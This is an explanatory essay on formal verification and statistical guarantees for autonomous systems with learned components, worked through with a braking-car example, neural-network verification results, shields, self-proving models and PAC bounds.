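# Adaptability and provable correctness in autonomous systems that learn from data

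## What it means for an autonomous system to be correct

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without direct human control, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or an inspection drone. Many of these systems contain a learned component, usually a neural network, which engineers train on data instead of programming its behaviour by hand. In a driverless car, this component may detect pedestrians in a camera image or choose the steering and braking commands.

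Engineers use learning because they cannot list in advance every situation a machine will meet. Cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery, have to carry out many tasks in many environments and cope safely with situations their designers did not anticipate (Fulton and Platzer, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Such systems can injure people, so there is a strong case for proving that they work correctly. "Correct" has an exact meaning in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with such proofs, but usually a looser one in machine learning. Researchers disagree about how much of the exact meaning can apply to a system that learns.

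### What a formal proof consists of

A formal proof of correctness shows that every behaviour allowed by an environment model meets a specification. This result is called a formal guarantee. The environment model is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave, for example how fast a car slows down when it brakes. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of which behaviours count as correct, for example that the car never touches an obstacle. Unlike test drives, which cover a finite number of speeds and distances, a proof can cover all of them, including combinations that no one has tried.

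Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the obstacle is a distance d away. The environment model assumes that d shrinks at the rate v and that, under full braking, v falls at a constant rate b until the car stops. The specification is that d always stays above zero. The controller's one rule is to start braking fully before d falls to v²/(2b), the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and b = 5 m/s², that distance is 400/10 = 40 m.

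The proof that this rule works uses the margin d − v²/2b, which stays constant while the car brakes. During braking, d shrinks at the rate v, and so does v²/2b, because its derivative is v·(−b)/b = −v. The margin was positive when braking began, so it is still positive when the car stops. At that point v is zero and the margin equals d, so the car has stopped short of the obstacle, whatever its initial speed.

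Published proofs use the same core condition but model more of the environment. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) requires the robot's distance from an obstacle to exceed v²/2b + Vv/b, where V is the obstacle's highest possible speed. The second term is how far the obstacle can move while the robot brakes. For the car above, a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would add 6 m. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car in a single highway lane does not collide with another car ahead or behind, however long the trip lasts. They set a limit on reaction time, since a car moving at 20 m/s can travel 10 m before it responds if its controller observes the road only every half second. They also assume that the car can always brake at some minimum rate. The proof represents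 that rate with a symbol, and engineers who apply the result have to supply a value that is true of their car and their roads.

Suppose the brakes supply 5 m/s² on a dry road, and then it rains. On the wet road they supply only 3 m/s², so the car needs 400/6, or about 67 m, to stop. It follows its rule, starts to brake just over 40 m from the obstacle, and hits it at nearly 13 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its premise that the brakes supply 5 m/s² is false on this road. As the car brakes, v²/2b, calculated with b = 5, shrinks at only 0.6 times the rate at which d shrinks, so the margin that the proof held constant runs out. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) distinguishes showing that the controller works safely within the model from showing that the model suitably covers what really happens. The proof for the dry road shows only that the controller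 works safely within the model.

An obvious fix is to assume weaker braking. If the engineers redo the proof with 3 m/s², the car stops in time on the wet road, but it must also start braking 67 m away on dry days. Ice that allowed only 1 m/s² would require 200 m, and a car that kept this distance from everything would be of little use in a city. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe the same difficulty for underwater vehicles in ocean currents. If engineers overestimate the currents, they may find no plan that meets the specification, and if they underestimate them, the vehicle may fail catastrophically.

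### Stating what counts as correct

"Never touches an obstacle" is a statement about an entire run of the system, and formal methods has languages for such statements, most commonly linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the car is moving", and adds operators for time. "Always p" means that p holds at every moment, and "eventually q" means that q holds at some moment. The car should satisfy "always d > 0" and, once it has begun to brake, "eventually v = 0". Operators can also be combined, so for a robot that patrols a building, "always eventually in the kitchen" means that it keeps returning to the kitchen for as long as it runs.

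These formulas differ in how much of a run an observer has to see to decide whether they are true. A single crash shows that "always d > 0" is false, but no drive of finite length can show that it is true, because the car could crash later. One stop is enough to show that "eventually v = 0" is true, but no amount of waiting can show that it is false. A finite-horizon property can be decided either way after a fixed number of steps. For example, if the controller acts ten times a second, fifty steps are enough to decide whether "the car stands still within five seconds of braking" is true. The property is true on the dry road, where the car stops after 4 seconds, and false on the wet road, where it needs 6.7 seconds.

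The braking model of the environment has one outcome for each action, which is too simple when the result of an action is uncertain. A Markov decision process (MDP) lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. In an MDP for the car, the action "brake" in the state "20 m/s, wet road" might have a 0.95 probability of leading to a state in which the tyres grip and a 0.05 probability of leading to a skid. With such a model, engineers often cannot prove that the car always stops, but they may be able to prove that it stops with at least a certain probability. This is also a formal guarantee, and it depends on the 0.95 being right, just as the earlier proof depended on the figure of 5 m/s².

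Proofs about long or endless runs often rely on a certificate, a mathematical object that guarantees the specification holds if it meets certain conditions. The margin d − v²/2b is a certificate for "always d > 0". It is a barrier function, a type of function that is positive or zero in safe states. Tumova and colleagues require that in every safe state, some available action keeps the rate of change of a barrier function h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may therefore fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and may not fall at zero. Full braking on the dry road keeps the car's margin constant, so the condition holds. Certificates are useful because they allow a claim about the whole future to be proved by checking conditions one moment at a time.

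### What learning provides instead

A learned component comes with a different kind of evidence, an average over data, such as the finding that a network chose the right action in 99.9% of test cases. Engineers start with a network that has many adjustable parameters, run it on examples, and change the parameters step by step to reduce its average error. They then measure the error on examples they had kept back. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trying actions, and the aim is to raise its average numerical reward rather than to reduce its average error on examples.

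A low average error rate doesn't show whether the errors are dangerous. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% means 36 wrong decisions. The rate would be the same whether all 36 were harmless or all fell in the four seconds after a child stepped into the road.

The figure also applies only to conditions like those in the data. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions of use, as when a braking controller trained during a dry summer is used in autumn rain. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, expect even well-trained perception to be reliable only with some probability, and only on data distributed much like the training data. The newest and largest networks still have this problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in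 *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, looked at cars, drones and robots that use large general-purpose models for perception and planning. They conclude that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, or that it fails safely under distribution shift.

A learned controller may still do better on the wet road than the proved one. If its training included rain, it may brake earlier when the road shines. If it keeps learning during use, it may detect that the car is slowing less than usual and leave more room next time. Engineers want this adaptability, and the fixed 40 m rule lacks it. But even if the adjusted controller stops in time on twenty wet roads, nobody has yet specified the speeds and braking rates for which it will stop in time, or how often it may fail.

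### Probably approximately correct

One way to make such a statement is a statistical guarantee, a bound on how often the system violates its specification, inferred from samples. The best-known form is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A result is PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data drawn, it is within ε of correct or optimal. For the car, let the error be the probability that it fails to stop in time on a new approach to an obstacle, drawn from the same range of conditions as the tests. The guarantee then reads:

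P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Setting ε = 0.01 means claiming that the car fails on at most one approach in a hundred. Setting δ = 0.05 means there is at most a one-in-twenty chance that the sample of test approaches was misleading and this claim is false. For example, the sample might by bad luck have contained almost no wet roads, so that the tests supported a failure rate of 1% when the true rate could be 5%. ε already allows for a crash on one approach. But if the sample was misleading, the stated failure rate is wrong, and nothing in the engineers' data shows it.

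A tiny δ does not make a car safe. If engineers reduced δ to one in a million but left ε at 1%, they would be almost certain of a claim that still allows a car facing ten obstacles a day to hit one every ten days on average. Both numbers also apply only to the conditions from which the test approaches were drawn. If every test took place in summer, neither ε nor δ accounts for driving in November rain.

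### The tension as the field describes it

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports the findings of three US workshops, held in 2019 and 2020, where people from universities, industry and government discussed how people could come to trust autonomous systems. It describes the central role of learning and adaptation as perhaps the most remarkable difference between autonomous systems and earlier safety-critical ones. Formal verification assumes certain knowledge about the system and its environment, but this knowledge changes while a learning system runs, so verification at design time is unlikely to be enough. Instead of "design, verify, and deploy", the report calls for engineers to verify provisionally, keep checking whether the assumptions still hold, and keep revising the design.

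In the braking example, a change in either the environment or the system can invalidate the proof. Rain invalidates the proof for 5 m/s² even if the car has no learned component. An update to a learned controller can invalidate a proof even on a dry road, because the proof was about the controller before the update. A runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds, could detect the effect of rain by comparing the car's measured deceleration with the assumed 5 m/s². It would not detect a problem after a software update, because the brakes would still work as assumed, so the changed system needs reverification, which means checking the specification again for that system.

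In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes reinforcement learning as scalable but ungrounded, and reactive synthesis as reliable but rigid. Reinforcement learning scales to large and complicated tasks, but its theoretical guarantees no longer hold once engineers combine it with deep neural networks, and the controller may drift away from what its designer intended. Reactive synthesis starts from an environment model and a logical specification, such as that a warehouse robot should "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", and computes a controller that is correct by construction. However, it needs an explicit and finite model, and searching through all the model's states takes too much computation to be practical in the open-ended settings where learning does well.

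The contrast describes the two traditions fairly, but a neural network can still have formal guarantees. The controller in the highway study by Prebet and colleagues was a neural network, and they could state exactly which of its actions were safe because they had written the environment model and the specification by hand. Guarantees are harder to give when the model or the specification is missing, or when the model no longer matches the environment after the proof is finished.

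### Three questions and four views

Much of the disagreement about learning and correctness comes from confusing three questions: whether correctness is defined, whether anyone has established it, and whether it lasts. Topcu and colleagues reported problems with all three. They called the lack of unambiguous requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck for verification. They expected that engineers might formally verify a control module but would have to verify neural-network perception statistically. They also found that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all".

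A system can have a clear definition of correctness without strong or lasting evidence that it meets it, and it can perform well on tests without having such a definition. For the car on the dry road, correctness is defined and proved, but the result no longer holds once it rains. For a learned controller that has stopped in time on every test road, correctness is defined just as clearly, but the evidence is weaker because it consists of samples. The camera network that identifies obstacles for the car may agree with human labels on 99.9% of test images. That is solid evidence that it matches the labels, but no one has specified which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. More data would strengthen the evidence for the controller but would not give the camera network a specification.

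A verification result can stop holding because the system is used in conditions that differ from those assumed, or because the system has kept learning. Farrell and colleagues count both among the problems of change that autonomous systems face throughout their lives. Operating outside the known assumptions can invalidate verification results, and when an implementation changes, engineers have to work out how much of the earlier work they can reuse.

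Researchers hold four broad views of what to do. The first is to keep correctness absolute and make learning conform to it, either by verifying the network itself or by adding a shield, a verified program that replaces a learned component's action when that action could lead to a violation. The second is to state correctness as a probability, so that engineers claim only that the car stops in time on all but a small share of approaches. The third, close to Delgrange's, is that the system should learn a model of its environment from data, including the braking rate on today's road, and engineers should verify the system's behaviour against that model. The fourth is that proofs apply only to models of machines, so even a flawless proof cannot establish that this car will stop on this road.

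## First view: keep correctness absolute and fit learning to it

A proof can cover a system's behavior without describing how the system learns. The proof for the dry road shows that a car stops in time if it starts to brake more than 40 m from the obstacle. It holds for every controller that brakes this early, whether an engineer wrote the controller or a learning algorithm produced it. People who hold the first view therefore keep the standard of proof as it is and apply it to something other than the learning process. Engineers can prove properties of the network after training has finished. They can prove that certain actions are safe and let the learner choose only among those. Or they can let the learner produce any answer and have a trusted program check it before anyone acts on it.

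### Proving properties of a trained network

Once training ends and the parameters are fixed, a neural network is an ordinary mathematical function made up of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. A statement such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below 1.5" is then either true or false, regardless of any data. The range contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so a verification tool has to analyse them all together.

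The most common non-linear step is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose engineers want to know the largest output of this tiny network, whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes bounds on the values in the network one step at a time. Both inputs lie in [0, 1], so x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and its ReLU lies in [0, 1]. The same is true of the second term, so the method gives 2 as an upper bound on y. The true maximum is 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are negatives of each other and cannot both be positive. The method is sound, meaning that the true output never exceeds the bound, but the bound is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as independent. The method therefore could not prove the specification y ≤ 1.5, even though it is true.

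Modern tools get tighter bounds by passing linear bounds through the network instead of ranges. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The first term of y is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and the second is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x₁ and x₂, which shows that y is at most 1.

When the lines become loose too, as they do on larger networks, the tool splits the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. In this example, one case would be x₁ ≥ x₂, where the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂ is at most 1. The other case is its mirror image. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require about 10⁹⁰ cases. Verification is feasible only because good bounds rule out most of them without examining them.

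Verifying networks of that size was once barely possible. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues set out ten properties that these networks should have. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. At the 2026 competition each tool had just under two minutes per question, and three tools answered all 186. They proved that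 the property holds in 139 cases and refuted it in the other 47 by finding an input for which the network breaks it. Each of these inputs describes a specific encounter that engineers can examine.

The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. Its results on some of the benchmarks were as follows:

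| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller (stability) | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

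How hard a network is to verify depends on the operations it contains as well as its size. The tool answered every question about the largest network but just over 60% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, because transformers contain more complicated non-linear steps than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, so false proofs would probably have gone unnoticed.

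The traffic-sign row matters most for driving. Its three networks classified between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. Tools in the competition had to determine whether each network's answer for a given sign stays the same when every pixel may change by up to a small fixed amount. No tool proved that it does for any of the 45 questions, and the winner found counterexamples for 36. The sample has only three signs per network, but it shows that a classifier can score 96% on tests and still change its answer when an image changes slightly.

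Engineers can train a network so that such proofs become easier to find, but this makes the network less accurate. One competition benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. When the training allowed each colour value to change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change within that limit would make the network misclassify them. When the training allowed 8 steps, those figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5% for the same type of network. The proofs are also slow to compute, and even with 1,000 seconds per image, the tool left up to 14% of the images undecided.

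Most properties of image networks compare the network's answer on one image with its answers on similar images, so they don't specify what a pedestrian looks like. Properties of controllers can come closer to describing the safety of a whole system. For one benchmark, engineers combined a controller, the equations of motion and a learned certificate into a single network. The tools then had to check, over the whole range of states, that every state the certificate marks as safe satisfies the safety constraint and that the system never leaves those states once it is in them. The margin d − v²/2b meets the same two conditions for the braking car. The winner settled all twelve questions, proving six and refuting six, but the systems were small, with two to six state variables.

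A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect, and 955 from another tool whose developer had introduced a bug at the last minute. The winner had one incorrect answer, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Even then, most proofs would apply to exact arithmetic, which real computers only approximate.

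The main limitation of this approach is that the network has to stay frozen, since it must be verified again after every update. A proof made after training also cannot prevent accidents during training, which matters if a robot learns by trial and error among people.

### Confining the learner to safe actions

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues argue that the complexity that made learned robot controllers capable also limits how much confidence people can have in them. One response is to leave that complexity out of the proof. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) advises engineers to list every action the learning system is allowed to take in the environment model and prove that all of them are safe, without modeling exactly when the system will choose each one. His example is ACAS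 X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose decision table divides the possible situations into half a trillion regions. Verifying it region by region would have been infeasible, so the verification used a simpler description that covers many regions at once.

For the braking car, the proof has to establish when each action is allowed. Suppose the controller chooses an action every τ seconds and cannot change it in between. The car can brake at rate b, hold its speed, or accelerate at rate A. An action is safe if the car could still stop in time after carrying it out for the full τ seconds.

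If the car accelerates, it travels τv + Aτ²/2 during the cycle and ends it at speed v + Aτ. From that speed it needs (v + Aτ)²/2b to stop. Multiplied out, this is v²/2b + (A/b)(τv + Aτ²/2), so the car may accelerate only if

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aτ²/2 + τv)

At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 s, a car that accelerates for one cycle covers 2.01 m and then needs 40.8 m to stop from 20.2 m/s, so it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 42.8 m away. Holding its speed requires 42 m, with 2 m covered during the cycle and 40 m needed to stop. At 42.5 m the controller may hold its speed or brake, and at 41 m it may only brake.

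The proof works by induction. Whichever permitted action the car takes, d is still greater than v²/2b at the end of the cycle, so braking is still a safe choice in the next one. The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses among permitted actions, so even a controller that picks them at random is safe within these limits, and training only affects how well the car drives.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) built a learning method called justified speculative control on this idea. Engineers first model the environment as a repeating cycle in which the controller picks an action allowed by conditions like the one above, and the physics then runs for one cycle. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a collision.

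A second program, ModelPlex, then derives two runtime monitors from the model and proves them correct. The controller monitor checks whether the model permits an action in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the last movement matched the model's equations. For example, if a car moving at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it should slow to 19.5 m/s and travel 1.975 m in that time.

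The system repeats the same loop during training and use. It first uses the model monitor to check whether the last movement agreed with the model. If it did, the controller monitor removes all unsafe actions and the learner chooses among the rest. If it did not, the learner may choose any action. The system then carries out the action, observes what happens, and lets the learner update itself.

Fulton and Platzer proved that, if the model is accurate, every state this loop reaches is safe. The theorem holds for any reinforcement-learning algorithm and covers even the learner's earliest, least skilled attempts. The model counts as accurate if, for every state and every permitted action, it allows the movement that actually follows. This condition doesn't depend on the learner, so the only remaining uncertainty about safety is whether the environment model is accurate.

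The learner gets more freedom when the model turns out to be wrong because the list of safe actions came from that model. There are no longer grounds for trusting the list, and the action that would save the car may not be on it. But the theorem no longer applies, and by then it may be too late for any action to help. Suppose the car on the wet road, where the brakes supply only 3 m/s², starts to brake just over 40 m from the obstacle. After one cycle its speed is 19.7 m/s instead of the 19.5 m/s the model predicts, and the model monitor detects the difference. The obstacle is then about 38 m away, and the car needs almost 65 m to stop.

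Other researchers restrict the learner further when the model fails. Akametalu's *Provably Correct Learning* (2017) describes one such system, in which a small quadrotor helicopter learned to follow a flight path from scratch. The method calculates an unsafe set, made up of all states from which the worst possible disturbance could force a crash. The learner has full control until the quadrotor reaches the edge of this set, and then a safe controller takes over. At first the quadrotor dropped and the safe controller caught it, but after about a minute it could roughly follow the path. To avoid being too cautious, the system learns from data how large the disturbances are, which shrinks the unsafe set. When a measurement contradicts what it has learned, it enlarges the set again to include the current state. This helps if the quadrotor still has room to recover, but it would have come too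 late for the car on the wet road, just as the model monitor did.

### What confinement costs

Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. They trained two learners with the same simple algorithm, one inside the safe limits and one without them. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learner from 12,848 starting states, excluding those where a crash was unavoidable. A run counted as "steady" if the follower neither crashed nor lost the car ahead. They then repeated the test in a simulation that broke the model's assumptions by suddenly shifting the relative position of the cars in 5% of steps.

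| Simulation | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Confined | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Unconfined | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbances | Confined | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbances | Unconfined | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The confined learner never crashed when the simulation matched the model, as the theorem requires. But it fell behind and lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unconfined learner, but their figures show the opposite. Confinement mostly replaced crashes with falling behind. The confined learner had 10,492 fewer crashes than the unconfined one, 10,091 more runs in which it fell behind and only 401 more steady runs.

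Confinement is probably not the only cause of this poor performance. The unconfined learner still crashed from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps, so the algorithm had barely learned the task. The experiment therefore cannot show how much confinement would hurt a learner that drove well. The results with disturbances are more encouraging, because the confined learner crashed only five times even though the theorem no longer applied. In another test, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the learner for moving back towards states that the model described correctly. When disturbances occurred in half of all steps, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

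Falling behind did not violate the specification, which only ruled out collisions. Fulton and Platzer point out that their model would even allow a car to do nothing but increase its distance from the car ahead. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) makes the general point that a system that refuses every useful task satisfies any specification that only lists what is forbidden. He therefore asks engineers to specify both the behaviours the system must be able to produce and those it may produce. Its actual behaviours have to include everything in the first set and nothing outside the second. For the cruise control, the first set would include following the car ahead at a reasonable distance. Safe limits alone cannot guarantee that, because it depends on what the learner chooses within them.

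Engineers can let the learner propose any action and have a shield replace the unsafe ones, instead of removing unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Platzer describes VeriPhy, a tool that generates such a shield automatically. The shield checks each command from any unverified controller against the conditions from the proof and vetoes those that fail. A chain of further proofs connects the safety theorem to the machine code that runs on the vehicle. Trusting the original proof requires fewer than 2,000 lines of KeYmaera X to be free of errors, however large the learned controller is.

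### Accepting only answers that come with a proof

A shield checks actions against a model of the physical world. Some tasks need no such model because the learner can supply everything the checker needs. For example, a program can check that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6 by confirming that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The equation shows that any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger. A learner that outputs 6 with the multipliers 3 and −1 has therefore proved its answer. If it outputs 12, the check fails because 12 does not divide 30. If it outputs 3, no whole-number multipliers will work, because any sum of whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

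Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, developed a general theory of learners that work this way, which they call self-proving models. The model gives an answer, and a verifier then questions it over one or more rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer. The verifier is a fast program that people write by hand for one particular task. Its most important property is soundness. For every input, every incorrect answer and every possible model,

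P(verifier accepts) ≤ s

where s is a small number called the soundness error. The bound holds even against a model that knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power.

This probability differs from the failure rate of a tested system because it comes from the verifier's random choice of questions, not from the data or the conditions of use. Engineers can make it as small as they like by adding independent rounds of questioning. If s is 0.01, three rounds reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to one in a million.

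Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, with probability at least β, it answers a typical input and convinces the verifier. Such a model is correct on at least a share β − s of typical inputs, so with β = 0.95 and s = 0.01 it is right at least 94% of the time. Nobody can tell which answers are wrong when an ordinary model has the same accuracy, but a self-proving model's verifier will almost certainly reject any wrong answer. This remains true after a distribution shift, though the model may fail more often.

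Soundness covers every possible model, including future versions of the current one, so the learner can change freely without a new proof. Amit and colleagues suggest two ways to train such models. A model can imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted, or practise with the verifier and learn from the exchanges that succeed. They prove that the first method works under mathematical assumptions that deep networks do not generally satisfy. If training goes badly, users get fewer accepted answers, but the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one stays the same. Amit and colleagues also trained a small transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its results.

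Mathematics suits this approach particularly well. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, mathematicians do not need to know how the system works or how often it makes mistakes, because Lean rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. Amit and colleagues regard models that write proofs in Lean and similar languages as self-proving models for those proof systems. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

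Gopinath would like to extend such checking to the actions of AI systems, for example when one agent in a team of AI agents proposes to commit the team to something. In his design, each component votes on a proposed change, and a supervising component checks that the change satisfies the shared rules before it takes effect. He proved in Lean that if every component and every supervisor meets its own obligations, the whole hierarchy meets its specification. The runtime system is still a proposal, and someone would have to show that the real software and its effects on the outside world match the mathematical description.

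### Why driving rarely has such a checker

Self-proving models need a verifier that someone is able to write. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) lists reliance on hand-written verifiers as a common feature of this kind of work. A few lines of code are enough for arithmetic, but a verifier for a camera network would need a specification of a pedestrian, and there isn't one. Having a person check each answer would not solve the problem either. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of the research on verifying AI outputs assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, but real people do.

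Driving decisions also concern the future. The multipliers 3 and −1 are sufficient evidence about the divisors of 84 and 30, but whether it is safe to accelerate depends on what the brakes and other road users will do over the next few seconds, and no output from the network can settle that. A proof about driving therefore has to start from a model of the environment. Given such a model, the shield serves as the checker by confirming, for each proposed action, that the car could still stop in time.

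The two kinds of checker also differ in what happens after a rejection. A mathematician whose AI system produces an invalid proof loses some time and can ask for another. A car has to do something within the next tenth of a second, even if the checker has rejected every action the network proposed. The engineers must therefore supply a fallback that they have proved safe in advance, which for the car in the example is full braking.

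Finally, the shield relies on sensors to measure the distance to the obstacle. Platzer argues that proofs can eliminate safety-relevant errors in control, but only if the errors in sensing stay within known bounds. If engineers know that the measured distance is never wrong by more than 1 m, they can add a metre to the braking condition and require 43.8 m instead of 42.8 m before the car may accelerate. No such margin helps if the camera network misses a pedestrian completely, because the shield then operates as if the road were clear. Platzer considers finding trustworthy bounds on sensor errors the real remaining challenge. Engineers usually have a count of how often a camera network was wrong in tests, rather than a bound on its errors.

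## Second view: state correctness as a probability

People who hold the second view base claims of correctness on the error rates that engineers measure in tests. They replace "the car always stops in time" with a statement that tests can support, such as "the car fails to stop in time on at most one approach in a hundred". They regard this as an exact definition of correctness, even though it allows failures.

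### A failure rate as a definition

On every approach to an obstacle, the car either stops in time or fails to. If the approaches it meets in use come from a fixed range of conditions, each with a fixed frequency, then the car has a single failure rate. The claim that this rate is at most 1% is true or false whether or not anyone has tested the car. Each test must end with a verdict, so the specification must be a finite-horizon property. Claims about unlimited time need a different argument.

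Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the error of a neural network in this way. They add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

error = sum of O(x) over every input x for which N(x) ≠ f(x)

Here N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. Engineers call O the operational profile. Suppose 90% of a car's approaches are on dry roads, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% are on wet roads, where it fails 5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. That figure holds only for this profile. In a month when half the approaches are on wet roads, the same car's failure rate is 2.55%.

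Safety engineers already work with this quantity. Bensalem and colleagues point out that it equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. For an emergency shutoff valve, this is the chance that the valve stays open when it should close. The requirement on the valve is still precise when stated as a probability, and the second view treats requirements on learned components the same way.

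Nobody can observe the true failure rate, so engineers have to infer it from samples. Bensalem and colleagues therefore set the following target for a specification φ written in temporal logic:

P(err(φ) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

This has the PAC form, where err(φ) is the error in the claim that the system satisfies φ. If φ is "the car stops in time", err(φ) is the share of approaches where the car fails to stop in time.

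They contrast this "probabilistic" view of safety with a "binary" one, in which engineers find the exact boundary of safe operation and stay inside it. They think the binary view works mainly for traditional systems with simple, predictable behaviour. They argue that neural network failures are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real-world task is unlikely to exist, and that uncertainty about the environment makes deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice. This argument is strong for camera networks, which have no specification to prove, but weaker for controllers, as the highway proof by Prebet and colleagues shows.

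### Guarantees about learning and guarantees about one network

A PAC guarantee can apply to a learning procedure or to a single finished network. Leslie Valiant was concerned with learning procedures when he introduced PAC learning in 1984. A guarantee for a procedure holds before anyone has collected the data, and it means that the procedure will, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a network whose error is at most ε. Testing a finished network takes far less data, but the resulting guarantee applies only to that network.

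To see how much data the learning guarantee takes, suppose that a learner chooses from a finite set H of possible networks and always finds one that makes no errors on its m training examples. Call a network bad if its true error is above ε. A bad network gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner can go wrong only if at least one bad network gets every example right. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the individual networks, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Mathematicians call this step the union bound. Requiring the result to be at most δ and solving for m gives

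m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A network with a million 32-bit weights can take 2^32,000,000 different forms, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With ε = 0.01, the learner needs about 2.2 billion examples. Choosing δ = 0.05 accounts for only 300 of them. The total is so large because the guarantee covers every learner that fits its examples, including one that picks the worst network consistent with them. Real training methods usually pick much better networks, but the formula doesn't take this into account.

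After training, only one network matters. Engineers freeze it and run it on M fresh samples, which played no part in training. If its true error is above ε, the chance that it makes no errors on them is below (1 − ε)^M. They therefore need

(1 − ε)^M ≤ δ

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 299 error-free samples are enough, since 0.99^299 is 0.0495. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size, so these samples support the same claim about a network with 13,000 weights as about one with a billion.

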